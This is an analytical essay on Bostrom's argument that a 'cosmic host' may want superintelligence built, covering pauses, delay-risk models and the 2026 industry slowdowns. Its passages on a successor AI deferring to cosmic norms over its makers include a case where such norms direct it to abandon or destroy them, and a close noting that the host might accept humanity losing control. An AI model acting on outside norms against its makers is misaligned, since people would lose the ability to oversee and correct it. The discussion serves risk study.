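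Some writers hope for a bargain in which humans build a successor that respects cosmic norms and it looks after them in return. Humans would have done their part before the successor had to do its own, but it might still keep its side if it saw its treatment of its makers as evidence of how similar AIs elsewhere treated theirs. Like all evidential cooperation, this requires a strong correlation between its choices and those of the other AIs. The successor must also care how makers fare in places it can never see.

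Living people would be safer if the successor came to care about them directly before it had the power to do without them. It could have duties to both the cosmic host and its makers, just as a judge who must be impartial in court can still have duties to her parents. The case is harder if the host's norms tell the successor to abandon or destroy its makers. The derivative reasons for deferring to the host don't extend to wishes to hurt people. The makers could build the same exception into the successor, so that it would never be permitted to kill them, however much weight the evidence led it to give cosmic norms.

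## Whether advanced civilisations would want a successor built, and how soon

The makers of the self-copying machines could still decide to build no successor, or to wait. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host may want us to build superintelligence, and tentatively suggests that it may want this fairly soon.

Bostrom starts from the premise that cosmic norms have little influence here now. If no member of the cosmic host can reach our region, the host can affect it only through whoever lives here, and humans are poor intermediaries. We mostly don't know what cosmic norms require, we often lack any motive to follow them, and we could do little about them beyond one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and understanding the reasons for them, and it would have the technology to apply them across many galaxies. So a host that cares what happens here may want a superintelligence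 here.

Bostrom adds the condition that the host must expect our region to go better with a superintelligence than without one. Whether it does depends on the host's values and on the kind of superintelligence we are likely to build. A merely cooperative one could still be a useful trading partner and help uphold the cosmic order, but a quarrelsome one might be worse than having none.

### A successor that would switch itself off

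Some hosts might not want a superintelligence built here. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Its makers wouldn't have to guess the host's wishes, because they could leave that question to the superintelligence, which would be better placed to answer it.

Suppose the host is equally likely to welcome the successor or to want it gone. The successor's continued existence would be worth 10 to the host in the first case and −10 in the second. If the successor can't shut down, its expected value is 0. If it always recognises when it is unwelcome, and shuts down after doing 1 unit of harm, its expected value rises to 4.5. If it judges the host's wishes correctly only 80% of the time, and shutting down by mistake is worth 0, its expected value is still 2.6.

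These figures assume that the successor does little harm before it shuts down. Bostrom accepts that never creating a superintelligence could differ in value from creating one and later switching it off. By the time it shuts down, the successor might have mined living moons, or launched machines that nobody could recall and that would each have to decide to shut down too. People might also have come to depend on it for food and medicine. A host that cared about those people might prefer the successor to stay, even if it would rather nobody had built one.

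The claim that a host-aligned superintelligence would suit almost any host is also close to true by definition, since such a superintelligence would do what its host wanted. The claim doesn't show how likely a host is to get one. A successor that didn't care about the host would have no reason to shut down when the host wanted it to.

### What a delay would change

A delay could matter to the host because time passes, because superintelligence may then never arrive, or because it may arrive with a different character.

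Bostrom thinks the passage of time itself matters comparatively little, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. It could matter more if the host cares about beings who are alive now. He estimates that 5% of all the humans who ever existed are alive today, and that 1.4% of those now living, or around 60 million, die each year. But 1.4% of 8 billion people is 112 million, and 60 million is only about 0.75%. The 60 million is right, since Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The 1.4% may come from dividing one by a lifespan of 70 years, which gives the death rate only in a population of constant size. The lower rate supports his conclusion, because it means a year's deaths are only about 0.04% of all the humans who ever lived.

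Digital minds could make short delays matter more. If their number doubles every year, one more year before superintelligence would roughly double the total time these minds live before it arrives. Whether that is bad depends on how their lives go, and people could restart many of the minds that stop running.

If we live in a simulation, a delay could either save or cost the simulators money. If they plan to end the simulation in a fixed year, a later superintelligence may leave them less to compute. If they plan to end it when superintelligence arrives, a delay makes them run it longer. The simulators could also continue the lives of people who had died in the simulation, which would make deaths during a delay less of a loss.

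Bostrom gives much more weight to the risk that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A host can wait a century for it, but will never get it if humanity dies out or stagnates for ever. He thinks most delays would make this failure more likely, but he allows that racing might start a war that destroys the world in cases where a slower approach would have succeeded.

He considers the current yearly risk of extinction quite low, but he is less sure that the risk of permanent stagnation is low, because the process that causes it may already have begun and may become irreversible long before progress stops. He also expects both risks to rise soon. New biotechnology and autonomous weapons could make extinction more likely, while AI that censors dissent and detects lies could help one ideology stay in power forever.

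Some of these dangers would come from AI that falls short of superintelligence, so the effect of a delay depends on which systems it covers. Halting all AI development would hold back some of these dangers, but halting only the most advanced systems would let weaker AI spread with no superintelligence that might control it.

The effect of delay on the successor's character is the least clear. More time would probably help researchers solve alignment, and the reasons for respecting cosmic norms might become better known. But chips would also accumulate, so a later superintelligence might improve more explosively, which could make alignment harder.

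It is also unclear whether the host would want us to solve alignment. Modest resources can largely satisfy human values, so the host might prefer an AI that shares those values to one that wants every galaxy. This would hold if alignment failures produced AIs with various competing, resource-hungry goals. But if they always produced the same goal, and most of the host's members had arisen from such failures, those members might welcome another AI like themselves, however many resources it wanted.

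Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the host would disfavour delays that make permanent failure much more likely. If a delay doesn't do this, he thinks the host may prefer us to solve alignment first, as long as the resulting superintelligence is friendly enough to the host.

### Two six-month pauses

Two pauses of the same length can carry very different risks. In Bostrom's Scenario A, many developers are racing, and one is about a year ahead. When it works out how to build superintelligence, it voluntarily waits six months to check that its safety mechanisms work. In Scenario B, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced models for six months.

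Bostrom thinks a global moratorium (Scenario B) is more likely to prevent superintelligence permanently than a pause by the leader (Scenario A). The leader's pause is limited because competitors will eventually catch up. During a global moratorium, public hostility to AI may harden, and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain influence and reasons to extend it. He is similarly wary of delays caused by widespread stigma against AI or a general collapse of society.

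In Scenario A, the developer's lead shrinks from a year to six months, and the pause does nothing to make its competitors careful. Scenario B would stop the race but would also keep safety researchers from running the models they most need to study. So the two pauses could differ in how much they improve safety as well as in how likely they are to become permanent.

### How much extra risk a delay could justify

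The host gets what it wants only if somebody builds superintelligence and it isn't hostile. Let n be the probability that nobody ever builds one, and h the probability that it is hostile if somebody does:

P(success) = (1 − n)(1 − h)

Suppose the host considers a hostile superintelligence exactly as bad as none. If n is 5% and h is 20% without a delay, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. If a delay cuts h to 15%, it helps as long as:

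(1 − n) × 0.85 > 0.76

This holds while n stays below about 10.6%. For illustration, suppose a pause by the leading developer raises n to 6% and a global moratorium raises it to 12%, with the same gain in safety:

| Choice | Nobody builds superintelligence | Hostile if it arrives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5% | 20% | 76.0% |
| Leader pauses | 6% | 15% | 79.9% |
| Global moratorium | 12% | 15% | 74.8% |

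Of the two, only the leader's pause is worth having, though a moratorium that raised n to just 9% would be too. The acceptable delay depends heavily on the risks that build up each year. If each year of delay carries an extra 1% risk of permanent failure, the host could accept about six years of delay for the same gain in safety. At 0.1% a year it could accept about 60 years, and at 5% only about 14 months.

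The result also depends on the assumption that both failures are equally bad. If a hostile superintelligence is as bad as a friendly one is good, relative to having none, the delay is worthwhile until n reaches about 18.6%. If a hostile one gives the host half the value of a friendly one, the limit falls to about 7.6%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two kinds of risk from humanity's point of view. As Bostrom summarises the model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. For example, if the chance of a safe launch is 80% and the background risk is 1% a year, another year of waiting has to raise that chance to more than about 80.8% to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers who value their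 own survival might rationally take even bigger gambles, so better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

### A host that would rather we waited

All these calculations assume that the host wants a friendly superintelligence here. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes advanced civilisations that might have ethical reasons not to interfere elsewhere, including a fear that expansion into space could spread suffering on a large scale. Such a civilisation might well prefer that we not expand either. A civilisation that lay dormant to save its resources would mainly want nobody to take them, and humanity couldn't take them without superintelligence.

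Let q be the probability that the host would prefer us to build nothing, and count building nothing as a success if it does. With the figures in the table, the moratorium becomes better than no delay once q exceeds about 15%. Bostrom could object that a friendly successor would shut itself down for such a host. Counting those shutdowns as successes raises the threshold only to about 17%, because a hostile successor would keep running.

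The host's silence doesn't help us estimate q. A host that can't reach us would be silent whether it wanted us to hurry or to stop. Simulators could intervene, so their silence may be weak evidence that they are content with our present course. But we should equally expect silence if they want us to choose freely, or if there are no simulators.

Bostrom's draft also contains a reason for caution that applies to nearly any host. He suggests that cosmic norms may cover the path we take and our attitudes, as well as the final result. He thinks the host may favour paths that make it highly probable *both* that we get superintelligence and that it is a good cosmic citizen. A developer who cut safety checks to please the host might therefore break cosmic norms.

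A developer who wanted to hurry for profit or glory could easily cite the host as an excuse, since nobody can check what the host wants. Honest developers could also misjudge what it wants. Suppose ten of them independently consider whether the host wants an immediate launch, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it does. The chance that at least one launches by mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) and proposed a principle of conformity. By that principle, a developer who alone believed that the host favoured haste should probably hold back.

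Bostrom argues only that the host may want superintelligence and might favour a short timeline, and he doesn't offer an all-things-considered verdict. His argument seems too weak to justify launching a system that developers would otherwise consider unsafe. It is a better reason to avoid making a pause permanent by accident.

### Timing for people who are alive now

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if we consider only the interests of existing people. He sets aside aliens, simulations and non-causal decision theories, which he calls "arcane" but considers important, so the cosmic host plays no part in the argument.

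He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy compared with never launching if:

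(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The comparison leaves out the option of waiting and treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40, so the figure should not be read as an acceptable level of risk. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin between dying immediately and doubling the years they have left. In his models that give extra years less weight, the best wait is somewhat longer.

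In his basic timing model, p is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the model favours launching immediately. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits:

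| Yearly fall in risk | If the risk starts at 20% | If the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is very slow, because people die faster than the risk falls. When progress is very fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

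Safety work probably won't proceed at a constant rate, though. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

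Both papers therefore favour a short, late pause over a long, early one, but for different reasons. Deaths from disease and old age largely determine the result in the 2026 paper but count for little in the argument about the host. Suppose that waiting 100 years would lower the risk of a hostile superintelligence from 20% to 15% and raise the risk of never building one from 5% to 8%. The chance of success would rise from 76% to 78.2%, so the host should prefer to wait, even though nearly everyone now alive would die in the meantime.

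The 2026 paper also discusses pauses in more detail. Bostrom still finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, but he thinks the leader is now only a few months ahead, which may be too short for Scenario A. He warns that a government moratorium could push AI work into the military, and that an international ban could become permanent or drive the work into secret programmes. But a global pause needn't take the form of Scenario B. Bostrom allows that the United States and China, if they were about equally advanced, might usefully agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance.

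The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people all things considered, but that this focus might be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but the critic's worry remains, because the phrase "swift to harbor" is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

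The pauses that AI developers announced in 2026 were mostly closer to Scenario A than to Scenario B, though none claimed to be ready to launch superintelligence. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run ten days later, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The four biggest developers then endorsed a slower pace in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive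 called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could rise as safety improved. These limits are more flexible than the ban in Scenario B, but government enforcement of them might require the kind of institutions that Bostrom fears would make a pause permanent. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Bostrom's host might well prefer that superintelligence be built even if humanity lost that control, as long as the superintelligence respected cosmic norms.
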